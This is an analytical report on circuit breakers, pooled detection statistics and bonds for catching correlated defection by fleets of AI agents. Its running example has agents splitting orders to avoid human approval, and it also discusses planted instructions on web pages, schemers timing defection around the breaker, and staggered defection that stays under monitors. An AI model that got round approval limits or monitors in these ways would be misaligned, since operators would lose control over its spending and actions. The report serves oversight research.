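# Detection and circuit breakers that scale with the size of correlated AI defection

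## What the breaker is for, and why copies of one model can defect together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, looks at the result and plans again. Companies run many copies of one agent side by side, and copies of one model can go wrong in the same way at the same time. Researchers have proposed adapting the circuit breaker used by stock exchanges, a rule that automatically slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a set level. An exchange halts trading when prices fall too far, and the operator of a group of agents could similarly halt purchases or code changes when too many agents misbehave at once. The breaker is meant to limit what the agents can take or damage before they stop. A breaker that scales responds faster or harder as more of them misbehave.

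### One defecting agent, and a thousand

Suppose a company runs 10,000 purchasing agents, all on one model, each buying supplies for one site. The fleet is all the running agents that one breaker covers, and N is its size, here 10,000. An agent may spend up to €1,000 per order on its own authority and must wait for a person to approve anything larger. An agent that needs a €1,500 part can avoid the wait by placing two orders of €750 with the same supplier. Splitting the order is defection, which means taking a gain that the operator trusted or instructed the agent not to take, whatever the agent's motive. The term comes from game theory and doesn't imply malice, so an agent that splits orders because its training rewarded finished tasks is also defecting. The number of defecting agents is n.

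The operator sees only the purchase log, not the agents' motives. A defection appears there as two orders from one agent to the same supplier on the same day that together exceed €1,000. Honest agents also produce such pairs, for instance when a site manager remembers another item in the afternoon. Suppose 2% of honest agents do so on any given day. With 10,000 agents, the log then holds about 200 pairs on a normal day, and if the agents behave independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14.

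Now one agent starts splitting an order every day. The expected count goes from 200 to 201, which nobody will notice. Checking each agent separately works better. The probability that an honest agent shows a pair on three given consecutive days is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so even a fleet of 10,000 honest agents has less than a 10% chance of containing one that does. After three days and €4,500 of unapproved spending, the operator has good reason to look at that agent.

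If 1,000 agents start on the same morning, the picture reverses. The 9,000 honest agents produce 180 pairs and the defectors 1,000, for a total of 1,180, which is seventy standard deviations above normal. Yet on that first day each defector's own log looks just like that of an honest agent with a forgetful site manager. The evidence is in the total. A number computed from the behaviour of many agents together is a pooled statistic, and a daily count is about the simplest one. (A more elaborate one, the CUSUM, is a running total of evidence for a change, which goes back to zero whenever it would fall below zero.)

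The thousand agents are a case of correlated defection, in which many agents defect because of a shared cause. The detection delay, D(n), is the time from the first split order to the alarm. The response time, R, is the time from the alarm until the defecting agents can do no more. It can continue after somebody presses a button, because orders already in a supplier's queue still ship. The loss before stop, L(n), is everything the agents take or damage between the start of defection and the completed stop. The kill switch, which a person or a breaker can operate, ends the agents' activity and access. Here it might cancel the fleet's payment credentials.

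### Why a thousand agents would do it on the same morning

Large numbers usually make behaviour predictable. If each agent defects on a given day with probability p = 0.001, independently of the rest, the operator should expect 10 defectors, give or take 3. Correlation changes this. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' defections, the standard deviation of n is

$$N\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)}$$

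and with ρ = 0.1 it comes to about 100 agents instead of 3. It also grows in proportion to the fleet, where independent errors would grow only with its square root. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, prove a related result for fleets that share a foundation model: the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that no increase in fleet size dilutes. Their parameters are illustrative, though, and so is the 0.1 above. How strongly real agents correlate is an empirical matter, and the evidence comes in pieces.

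The simplest reason copies of a model can defect together is that they have the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and receive the same input. Two copies differ only in their input and the software around them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance". When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which hurt them all. In another test, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests, and one run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs.

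Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models. The purchasing fleet, however, is closer to the laboratory case, because its agents share one employer, one set of instructions and one catalogue. If the approver goes on holiday in the last week of the budget year, thousands of agents face the same wait with the same deadline, and many of them will do whatever the model tends to do in that position.

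A second agent that checks the first may not help. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents on one model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which defeats redundancy. Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found in simulated financial markets that two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weaker models from the same company. That experiment measured correlated errors, not rule-breaking, and its result may not hold in other domains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

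A shared environment can also make many agents misbehave. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this environment-agent spread. Many agents work in the same code repository or read the same popular website, and anything there that makes one agent misbehave can do the same to the others. For the purchasing fleet, it could be one line on a supplier's page advising customers to split large orders for faster dispatch. Hostile text of this kind already exists. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

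A web page is also an input, so this cause overlaps with the last. The distinction is still useful to an operator because agents defect one by one as they visit the page, agents on other models may defect too, and removing the page stops new cases. It is uncertain how strongly such failures would correlate. Anderson notes several possible explanations, which imply different degrees of correlation.

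Behaviour can also pass from agent to agent. The best record of this comes from a few small German wikis. In May and June 2026 agents under test by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that they could edit the wikis from inside their closed test environments, and they used the pages to pass one another questions and answers for a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent could see before it wrote. An agent chose a page, a username or a wording with a probability close to that option's share of what was in view. For wordings the rule was

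$$P(A)=\mu_A+(1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,s$$

where s is the share of form A in view and the two μ terms are floors, the chance of writing a form out of habit even when only the other is visible. For terms coined on the wiki the floors summed to 0.09 on average, so nearly every use was a copy, and whoever wrote first set the convention. If the purchasing agents keep a shared file of tips on suppliers, one note about splitting orders could travel the same way.

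It might not, though, because De Marzo and colleagues measured the copying of names, pages and phrasing among agents already using the wikis, and a decision to break a rule may follow a different law. Tests with harmful content suggest weaker spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put an "infected" agent among five others on a coding project and let it send messages. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions gave near-total immunity. Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate, and cites agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face that justified continuing because their peers were doing it. Splitting an order is a shortcut for a task the agent already has, so it is probably more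 like the wiki tips than like an ideology.

None of these causes requires a prior plan. The older worry is scheming, in which a model holds a hidden goal across all its contexts and its copies behave well until they see a signal to defect. Anderson rates coordinated schemers as the more dangerous case, but points out that a safety argument fails if it rests only on evidence that current models lack such goals. The purchasing agents had no common goal beyond getting parts on time. For the breaker, the difference is mainly timing, since schemers could choose when to defect with the breaker in mind, while agents that react to a holiday or a web page defect when they encounter it.

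### The four parts of a breaker

A breaker consists of a measurement, a trigger, a response and a restart. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which agents trade with one another, covers all four. It suggests measuring things such as how quickly transactions between agents are rising, or how much control one group has over a resource. In the purchasing fleet, the measurement is the number of order pairs.

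The trigger is the level at which the breaker acts. If it is set at 242 pairs a day, three standard deviations above normal, the count will exceed it by chance roughly once in two years. This average time between alarms when nothing is wrong is called the false-alarm interval. The two-year estimate holds only if honest agents act independently, and copies of one model do not. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch seller after one small price cut, with no rule broken. Similarly, if a supplier stopped selling large boxes, hundreds of honest purchasing agents could order twice on one day. Such shared reactions would make the real false-alarm interval shorter, perhaps much shorter.

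Tomašev and colleagues propose responses ranging from higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. A response is graded if the penalty, delay or limit increases with the measured size of the defection. The researchers also want agents to post a bond, which is money or another asset that the agent or its operator forfeits if an overseer finds defection.

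Restart, an easy step to neglect, comes after someone has classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a few adversarial agents can push a population into a misaligned state that persists after the manipulation ends. If purchasing agents restart with the same file of tips, they may well resume splitting orders.

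A fixed breaker has one trigger and one action, so it pauses the whole fleet at 243 pairs and does the same at 1,180. A scaled breaker might hold suspect orders for an hour at 243 pairs, cut every agent's spending limit at 400 and cancel the payment credentials at 1,000. A fixed breaker can still react sooner to a larger defection, even though its action is the same. If the operator keeps a running count through a ten-hour working day, 100 defectors push the count past 242 after about eight hours, and 1,000 defectors do so after about two.

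### Does mass defection limit itself?

The self-limiting claim rests on that difference in speed. When more agents defect together, they are easier to detect and the breaker stops them sooner, so the loss grows more slowly than the number of defectors. In the running count, 100 defectors get through about 80 split orders before the alarm, and 1,000 defectors get through about 200, which is only two and a half times as many. Tomašev and colleagues come close to this claim when they suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful one, because overseers can regulate visible transactions without having to interpret an agent's internal reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues give a reason to measure the group, because the patterns they found do not show up in any one agent.

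One objection is that the damage comes before anyone can act. In Nagaraj and Lee's version, the sharpest, if a harmful action is irreversible and the breaker can't affect when it happens, the probability of eventual catastrophe is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention. This result depends on the breaker having no effect on timing, and a rule that holds every order for an hour before dispatch would seem to break that condition. But many actions have no such delay, and agents are quick. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, Ayham Boucher of Cornell University contrasts the time it takes people to assemble a group of security experts with the speed at which agents can settle on a plan.

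Defection can also escape notice by spreading across organisations or over time. Reid and colleagues describe planted instructions that move from company to company while each company sees only a small local anomaly. In staggered defection, few agents act in any one period. Suppose each of the 1,000 purchasing agents splits a single order, with ten agents doing so each day for a hundred days. The operator sees about 210 pairs a day instead of the usual 200, which is well within normal daily variation, and a check on individual agents finds no repeat offender. The unapproved spending still adds up to €1.5 million, the same as if all 1,000 had split their orders in one day and nobody had stopped them.

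## Calculating the loss before the agents are stopped

If the defectors all start at once instead of taking turns, the loss before stop is simple to calculate. Let g be the gain per agent per hour. A defector takes g for every hour of the detection delay D(n), and goes on taking it for the response time R. For n of them,

$$L(n)=n\,g\,\bigl(D(n)+R\bigr)$$

This assumes that g stays constant and that no agent drops out early. If agents start on different days, the operator has to add up each one's active hours. Each purchasing agent splits one €1,500 order per ten-hour working day, so its g is €150 of unapproved spending per hour.

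Winn Schwartau introduced the idea of adding detection time to response time in 1999, as time-based security. In his example, a jewellery shop has no protection, the alarm trips after one second and the police arrive two minutes later, so robbers have 121 seconds. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values in a public database of security incidents. The 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact discovery time took an average of 198 days to discover. That average is rough because most entries in the database lack timings, but when detection takes months, a few minutes more or less in the response hardly matter. A large group of defecting agents, however, may trigger detection within minutes, and then most of the loss comes after the alarm.

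### When a larger group takes less

Ten times as many defectors take ten times as much per hour. For their total to be smaller, the operator has to stop them in less than a tenth of the time. In general, total loss falls as n rises only if the time to a completed stop falls more than in proportion to n. Writing T(n) for D(n) + R, the condition for a group k times as large is

$$\frac{T(kn)}{T(n)}<\frac{1}{k}$$

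The purchasing fleet fails this test because going from 100 defectors to 1,000 only cut the time to the alarm from about eight hours to two. Unapproved spending at the alarm therefore rose from €120,000 to €300,000. If the operator needs another hour to cancel orders already with suppliers, the totals become €135,000 and €450,000, because that hour costs €15,000 with the small group and €150,000 with the large one.

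"Mass defection limits itself" can mean that either the loss per defector or the total loss falls as more agents defect. The loss per defector falls if the time to a completed stop gets even slightly shorter, but the total loss, which matters to whoever has to pay for the damage, falls only if the inequality above holds.

### Three ways the delay can depend on n

Some checks take the same amount of time no matter how many agents defect. If an auditor reads the purchase log every Friday, agents that start splitting orders on Monday have until Friday, whether there is one of them or a thousand. D is then constant and loss is proportional to n, so defection doesn't limit itself in either sense.

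A running pooled statistic does better. Suppose each defector adds evidence at a steady rate and the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches a fixed level. Twice as many defectors get there in half the time, so D = c/n, where c is how long a lone defector could continue before the alarm. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$L(n)=gc+n\,g\,R$$

The defecting agents together take gc before the alarm, however many there are. Each then takes another gR, so the loss after the alarm grows with the size of the group.

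There is a theoretical reason to think that an overseer can't do much better than c/n. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, starts from a classical result about independent streams of data, n of which shift by μ standard deviations at the same moment. When the false-alarm interval γ is long, no detection rule can have an average delay much below

$$D\approx\frac{2\log\gamma}{n\mu^2}$$

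With hourly readings, a false-alarm interval γ of 5,000 hours (about seven months) and a shift of 0.65 standard deviations per defector, c is 40 hours. Doubling γ adds only about three hours, because c depends on the logarithm of γ. Actual rules fall further behind the bound as groups get larger. In Chan's simulations of 10,000 streams, n × D rose with n for every rule.

The delay can also fall with the square of n. A breaker that watches nothing but the fleet's total behaves roughly like this while defectors are few. They push the total up by an amount proportional to n, while all N agents contribute noise, and the time it takes to tell a shift from noise goes with the square of noise over shift. With D = c/n²,

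$$L(n)=\frac{gc}{n}+n\,g\,R$$

which falls until n = √(c/R) and rises after that. This is the only one of the three cases in which more defectors can take less in total. The reason is a weakness in the breaker, though. Chan's bound applies at every n, so total loss can fall only over a range where the breaker was slower than it had to be with small groups. One rule in Chan's simulations of 100 streams has this pattern, with n × D falling from 82 for one shifted stream to 68 for ten, then rising to 200 for all hundred. An operator who adds a good check on individual agents will catch small groups sooner and lose the pleasing downward slope, and should be glad to.

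To compare the cases in money, let g be $100 and choose c so that ten defectors always have four hours before the alarm.

| Detection delay | Response time | Loss, n = 10 | Loss, n = 100 | Loss, n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours for any n | 30 minutes | $4,500 | $45,000 | $450,000 |
| 40/n hours | 30 minutes | $4,500 | $9,000 | $54,000 |
| 400/n² hours | 30 minutes | $4,500 | $5,400 | $50,000 |
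| 4 hours for any n | 1 minute | $4,000 | $40,200 | $401,700 |
| 40/n hours | 1 minute | $4,000 | $4,200 | $5,700 |
| 400/n² hours | 1 minute | $4,000 | $570 | $1,700 |

Response time determines whether a larger group of defectors takes much more money. With a detection delay of 40/n hours and a half-hour response, a thousand defectors take twelve times as much as ten. With a one-minute response, they take only about 40% more. Faster detection can't make up for a slow response. At n = 1,000 and a half-hour response, shortening the detection delay from 40/n to 400/n² hours saves $4,000 of the $54,000 loss, and even instant detection would leave a loss of $50,000. Cutting the response to one minute instead saves $48,000.

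When D = c/n, the response accounts for half of the loss at n = c/R and for more than half at any larger n. This threshold is 80 agents for a half-hour response and 2,400 for a one-minute response. An operator whose fleet could produce more defectors than that should spend any additional money on stopping them faster.

A slow response to a software error cost the brokerage Knight Capital heavily in August 2012, though no AI was involved. According to the US market regulator, the SEC (2013), a faulty software deployment made the firm's order router send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm also hadn't linked the account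 that received the trades to its automated controls on overall exposure. Doing so might have stopped the router without anyone having to read an email.

An operator who can't shorten R can still limit the other quantities in the formula. Reid and colleagues recommend bounding n and g by limiting how many sub-agents (agents that another agent starts and directs) may run at once, how often they may call outside services and how many resources they may use. They also recommend a fixed lifespan, after which an agent cut off from its controller shuts down. This caps R even if the kill switch doesn't reach every agent.

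### Gains that change with the size of the group

So far we have assumed that each defector takes $100 an hour regardless of what the others do. If this rate, g, instead depends on the number of defectors, n, total loss falls as n grows only if g(n) × (D(n) + R) falls faster than 1/n.

Losses are harder to limit when agents help each other. Two purchasing agents might approve each other's orders, for example, and a larger group might find more ways to do this. Suppose g, the amount each agent takes per hour, grows with the square root of n, from $100 in a group of ten to $1,000 in a group of a thousand. For a larger group to take less in total, the time to a completed stop would now have to fall faster than 1/n^1.5. With D = 40/n hours, the thousand agents take $57,000 under a one-minute response and $540,000 under a half-hour response, ten times the earlier figures. The loss before the alarm,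 which was constant, now grows with n too.

Competition among the agents helps the breaker if they are competing for a limited flow. If a supplier pays out rebates at no more than $1,000 an hour and n defectors share them, each one's g is $1,000/n. The factor n cancels, so total loss is $1,000 × (D + R) and falls whenever detection or response gets faster. With D = 40/n hours and a half-hour response, ten agents take $4,500 and a thousand take $540.

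When agents are draining a limited stock, such as an account, by contrast, each can take the full g until nothing is left, so the loss follows the original formula until it reaches the account's balance. Something similar happened in August 2022 to the Nomad bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains. Copycats repeated the first attackers' transactions, and *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024) traced the transfers to 561 addresses. The loss was around $190 million, or about $340,000 per address. That average is a poor guide to Nomad's defences, because a skilled attacker could have forged a message to take all the liquidity of an asset in a single call, as *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on such bridges, points out. The bridge's holdings set the limit on the loss, however many attackers took part.

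The nearest evidence on which of these assumptions suits AI agents comes from studies of honest teamwork, and it is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found effects ranging from an 80.8% improvement on a financial task to a 70.0% decline on a planning task. The effect depended more on whether the task could be divided into parts than on the size of the team. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises with the number of agents, then falls as they repeat and contradict one another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 generally raised total output for the competent models but cut efficiency per agent, from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini.

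Running costs follow a similar curve. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications and found that each agent processed the least text in teams of around eight. But a large team can be expensive to run per agent and still take a great deal.

None of these experiments measured defection, and several of the models are now old, but the results suggest that g would level off or fall where defectors have to coordinate closely. The purchasing agents don't have to coordinate, because each can split its own orders alone. For them a constant g seems the safest assumption, at least until the suppliers run out of parts.

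### How large a bond has to be

A bond should make defection a losing bet. Suppose an overseer catches a defector with probability p and the defector keeps its gain G either way. It then gains G for certain and loses the bond B with probability p, so defection doesn't pay if

$$B\ge\frac{G}{p}$$

If the overseer also recovers the gain from those it catches, a smaller bond of G(1 − p)/p is enough. Polinsky and Shavell's encyclopedia article *law, public enforcement of* (2008) traces a closely related rule, that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

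Mistakes push the figure up. Let the overseer wrongly clear a share ε₁ of the guilty agents it examines and wrongly punish a share ε₂ of the innocent ones. Both errors narrow the difference between what a defector and an honest agent can expect to pay, and the condition becomes

$$B\ge\frac{G}{p\,(1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

With p = 0.5 and both error rates at 10%, the bond has to be 2.5 times the gain instead of twice. The value of p may be hard to estimate. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has other agents check the work and uses base detection probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67. The bond would then be between 1.5 and 3 times the gain. *AgentCity* also adjusts the probability for the number of colluding agents among the checkers, which matters if the checkers are copies of the same model as the defectors.

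The breaker determines G, because agents gain more the longer they have before it stops them. Suppose there is a fleet of 1,000 agents, with D = 40/n hours for n defectors, g = $100 per hour and a half-hour response. As n rises from 10 to 1,000, the gain per defector falls from $450 to $54, while the total gain rises from $4,500 to $54,000. A bond for each agent therefore needs to be quite a different size from a single pool for the whole fleet.

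The individual bond must cover the most that any one agent could gain, and that is what a lone defector takes in 40.5 hours, $4,050. At p = 0.5 each agent has to post $8,100, or $8.1 million for the fleet. The pool must cover the largest total, which here is the $54,000 that all 1,000 would take together, so $108,000 is enough. (The largest total doesn't always come from the largest group. With D = 400/n² hours and a one-minute response, a lone defector takes $40,000 and a thousand take $1,700, so the lone defector sets the size of the pool as well.)

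The pool is 75 times cheaper, but it deters only a party that receives the whole gain and would lose the whole pool, such as an operator profiting from its agents' defection. An individual agent's share of the pool is $108, too little to deter it from seeking a gain of $4,050. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) describes the same problem in blockchains, where participants deposit money as a guarantee of good conduct. If an attack only lowers the value of everyone's deposit, honest participants lose as much as the attackers, and an attacker can buy cooperation with almost no money. The paper proposes taking the culprits' deposits, requiring that an attack cost more than the greatest possible profit from it, and compensating the victims with the forfeited money. The three researchers work at EigenLabs, which develops such deposit systems, but their argument doesn't depend on its product.

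If all thousand agents are copies of one model that reason alike and defect together, each gains only $54, and an even chance of losing $108 is just enough to cancel that gain. The shared pool then works as well as individual bonds would, but it becomes less effective the more the copies act separately. Individual bonds require the operator to know which agents are defecting, and a pooled alarm shows only that some are, so p may be much lower for any single agent than for the fleet.

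The pool has to cover the case in which every agent defects at once. An insurer could use a smaller pool for a thousand independent agents, since they would hardly ever all defect together, but the floor that Nagaraj and Lee found for fleets on one model rules this out.

A larger bond costs the operator more, because capital tied up in it can't earn anything elsewhere. At 5%, $8.1 million in individual bonds costs about $400,000 a year. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a model of markets in which agents post deposits, raises the possibility that a large enough deposit could make cheating comparatively attractive, because its cost would use up the fees from honest work. The model excludes deposits that large by assumption, so this is a conjecture. More basically, an operator can't forfeit money it doesn't have, so if it can't afford G/p, the overseer has to raise p or stop the agents sooner.

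A bond set just above the estimated gain also leaves little room for error. In an earlier paper on liability, Polinsky and Shavell show that when a penalty is based on gain, a slight underestimate can make a harmful act worthwhile, even if the harm is many times greater. A similar error in a penalty based on harm usually doesn't matter, because the penalty remains far above the gain. The purchasing agents cause much more harm than they gain, since splitting an order saves an agent some waiting while the company loses control over €1,500. When harm exceeds gain like this, a bond based on harm leaves more room for error and more money for compensation. The bond is the operator's money in either case, so it mainly influences which model the operator chooses and how carefully the operator supervises it.

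### Harm that doesn't accrue by the hour

The formula multiplies three quantities as if they were independent, but in an attack they may get worse together. An intruder who plants instructions for the agents could also suppress the logs, which lengthens D, and give the agents wider permissions, which raises g. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Nagaraj and Lee found that expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. An operator who measures g on an ordinary day and D in a drill will probably underestimate L.

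Losses can continue after the agents are stopped. *The Law of Stop (2026)* describes an agent that sells off a portfolio before its owner can react, after which reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Knight, too, was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped. Other harm can't be reversed at all. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a reserve can compensate for lost money but can't make a leaked dataset secret again. They argue for making actions that cause such irreversible harm impossible in advance.

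Where that isn't feasible, the number of agent-hours before the stop, n × (D + R), still says something about the risk. Suppose each defecting agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of doing something irreversible, independently of the others. The probability that at least one does so is

$$1-0.999^{\,n(D+R)}$$

If D = 40/n hours and the response takes half an hour, ten defectors have 45 agent-hours and the probability is about 4%. A thousand defectors have 540 agent-hours, and the probability is 42%. A one-minute response lowers the probability for a thousand defectors to between 5% and 6%. In the remaining cases, a bond can only give the victims money.

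Some defection gains the agents nothing until it is complete. A half-copied encryption key may be worthless, for instance, so the loss is all or nothing. Under Schwartau's rule, a system is safe if P > D + R, where P, the protection time, is how long the attack takes, D is the time to detect it, and R is the time to respond. Farhang and Grossklags found few records that allow attack time to be compared with detection time. In the four incidents with usable figures for both, the thieves had the data out before anyone discovered them. In one of these, the theft took two days and discovery took fifteen.

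A larger group can shorten P as well as D. If an attack takes w agent-hours of work and the agents can divide it evenly, P is w/n. With D = c/n, the operator stops them in time only if

$$w>c+nR$$

If an attack takes 100 agent-hours and c = 40, a half-hour response can stop a group of fewer than 120 agents before it finishes, and a one-minute response can stop a group of fewer than 3,600. If the attack takes less than 40 agent-hours, the defectors finish before the alarm whatever the size of the group, so a faster response won't help.

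## Choosing what to monitor: how detection speeds up as more agents defect

How long a group can defect before the alarm sounds depends on what the breaker measures. In the purchasing fleet, an operator can monitor each agent's record, the fleet's daily count of order pairs, or a statistic that covers all agents but gives more weight to the most suspicious ones. With any of these, the operator has to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation, a problem statisticians have studied since factories began monitoring quality in the 1920s.

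### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest trigger, such as the limit of 242 pairs a day, compares only the latest figure with a fixed limit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), a review of the field, points out that ignoring earlier figures can make small changes very slow to detect. Suppose 14 purchasing agents each start splitting one order a day. The average count rises from 200 to 214, one standard deviation above normal. The count then has about a 2% chance of passing 242 on a given day, so the alarm takes 44 days on average to go off.

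CUSUM keeps the evidence from earlier days. To look for a rise of 14, the operator subtracts 207, the midpoint between 200 and 214, from each day's count and adds the result to a running total. The daily result averages 7 when the 14 agents are defecting and −7 when none are. The total never goes below zero, so a long honest period can't offset later defection. With the alarm set at 67, false alarms come about once in two years, as they do with the limit of 242. In this example, the agents start defecting on day 4.

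| Day | Order pairs | Pairs minus 207 | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 196 | −11 | 0 |
| 2 | 215 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 190 | −17 | 0 |
| 4 | 221 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 205 | −2 | 12 |
| 6 | 230 | 23 | 35 |
| 7 | 212 | 5 | 40 |
| 8 | 208 | 1 | 41 |
| 9 | 226 | 19 | 60 |
| 10 | 218 | 11 | 71 |

The alarm sounds on the seventh day of the defection, although no daily count comes near 242. On average, this alarm would take about ten days to sound, compared with 44 days for the fixed limit.

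The general formula is

$$W_t=\max\left\{0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}\right\}$$

where X is the latest observation, f₀ its probability density when the agents are honest and f₁ its density when some are defecting. If X has a standard deviation of 1 and defection raises its mean from 0 to μ, the added term is μX − μ²/2. An alarm threshold of log γ guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least γ. For a single stream of independent observations with known densities, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay.

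*Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) assumes the pre-change distribution f₀ is known because data from before the change is abundant. But a company that moved its fleet to a new model last week has only a week of data for estimating that model's f₀, since its earlier data describes the old model.

If defection spreads by copying, the loss may compound, so each extra period of delay does more damage than the one before. For a loss that grows by a factor β each period, Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM that also adds log β to the running total at every step. With 10% growth, this adds 0.095 per period, while honest behaviour subtracts 0.5 on average when μ = 1. The total climbs a little sooner, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the same interval between false alarms.

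### Three ways to watch ten thousand agents

Here, each of Chan's independent streams represents an agent. Each agent produces one normally distributed score per period, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moves from 0 to μ when the agent defects. Chan simulated this with N = 10,000, μ = 1 and γ = 5,000 periods, and counted the first period of defection as a delay of 1.

The maximum rule looks for the single most suspicious agent. For each agent, it adds up the scores over the last k periods and divides by √k to get a standardised score z. Since nobody knows when a defection began, it tries many values of k and uses the highest z. The alarm sounds when any agent's z²/2 passes a threshold, which Chan set at 15.9. A defector's z grows like μ√k, so with μ = 1, z²/2 is roughly k/2 and should pass the threshold after about 32 periods. In simulations, detecting a lone defector took 32.7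 periods on average. An operator who watched only that agent would need about 17 periods, but with 10,000 agents the threshold has to be higher because any honest agent can look guilty by chance.

In *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models*, Tartakovsky and Spivak (2023) discuss a closely related rule, which runs a separate CUSUM for each stream and raises an alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. They call it very simple but say that it performs poorly when many streams change. The alarm depends only on the highest CUSUM, so a hundred moderately suspicious agents trigger it no sooner than the most suspicious one would alone.

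At the other extreme, the plain total adds up all 10,000 scores each period and runs one CUSUM on the sum, so an agent with a score of 4 counts four times as much as an agent with a score of 1.

Chan's mixture rule also adds up the whole fleet, but it first transforms each agent's standardised score:

$$g(z)=\log\left[1+p_0\left(\lambda e^{z^2/4}-1\right)\right],\qquad \lambda=2(\sqrt2-1)\approx0.83$$

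Negative values of z count as zero. The constant p₀ is roughly the share of agents that the rule treats as potential defectors, here 0.01. An agent with z = 1 contributes 0.0006 to the sum, one with z = 4 contributes 0.37 and one with z = 5 contributes 1.7. An agent with z = 4 counts nearly 600 times as much as one with z = 1, so thousands of slightly raised scores from honest agents can't mask the high scores of a few dozen defectors. Again, the rule tries many possible starting times and uses the highest sum.

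The table gives Chan's simulated delays for the maximum and mixture rules. Chan didn't simulate the plain total, so its column is calculated as explained below. The last two columns multiply delay by n to give the take before the alarm in agent-periods. One agent-period is one agent defecting for one period.

| Defectors | Maximum rule | Mixture rule | Plain total | Take, mixture rule | Take, plain total |
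| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32.7 | 37.7 | about 3,300 | 38 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 13.3 | about 480 | 133 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 4.5 | about 14 | 450 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The maximum rule may be slightly better at catching a lone defector, though the standard error there is up to four periods. From ten defectors upwards the mixture rule is faster. (Chan's figures for the maximum rule look too high in the bottom rows. With the printed threshold, each of 10,000 defectors has about a 1-in-7,000 chance of being over the line in the fourth period, so at least one of them probably would be. The mixture rule would still win.)

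Under the mixture rule, mass defection limits the take per agent but not the total take. As the number of defecting agents grows from 1 to 10,000, the take per agent falls from 38 periods to 1, while the total rises from 38 agent-periods to 10,000.

### Chan's three ranges

The classical bound D ≈ 2 log γ/(nμ²) gives 17 periods for one defector, 1.7 for ten and 0.17 for a hundred. The mixture rule needed 37.7, 13.3 and 4.5. The ratio between them grows because the bound does not include the difficulty of finding the defectors. An operator who knew which hundred agents to watch could add up only their scores, but the breaker has to find them among 9,900 honest ones.

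Chan's theorem describes how much this costs as N grows. If n is well below log γ, the best possible delay is of the order of (log γ)/n, as in the classical bound. If n is well above √(N log γ), a good rule detects the defection in the first period. In the range between, the delay grows with the logarithm of N, and for the upper part of that range Chan's formula simplifies to

$$D\approx\frac{1}{\mu^2}\log\frac{N\log\gamma}{n^2}$$

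With N = 10,000 and γ = 5,000, the boundaries are at about 9 and 290 defectors. For 100 defectors, the formula gives about two periods, which is closer to the simulated 4.5 than the classical 0.17 is. It is still only a rough guide, because the theorem describes the limit of very large fleets.

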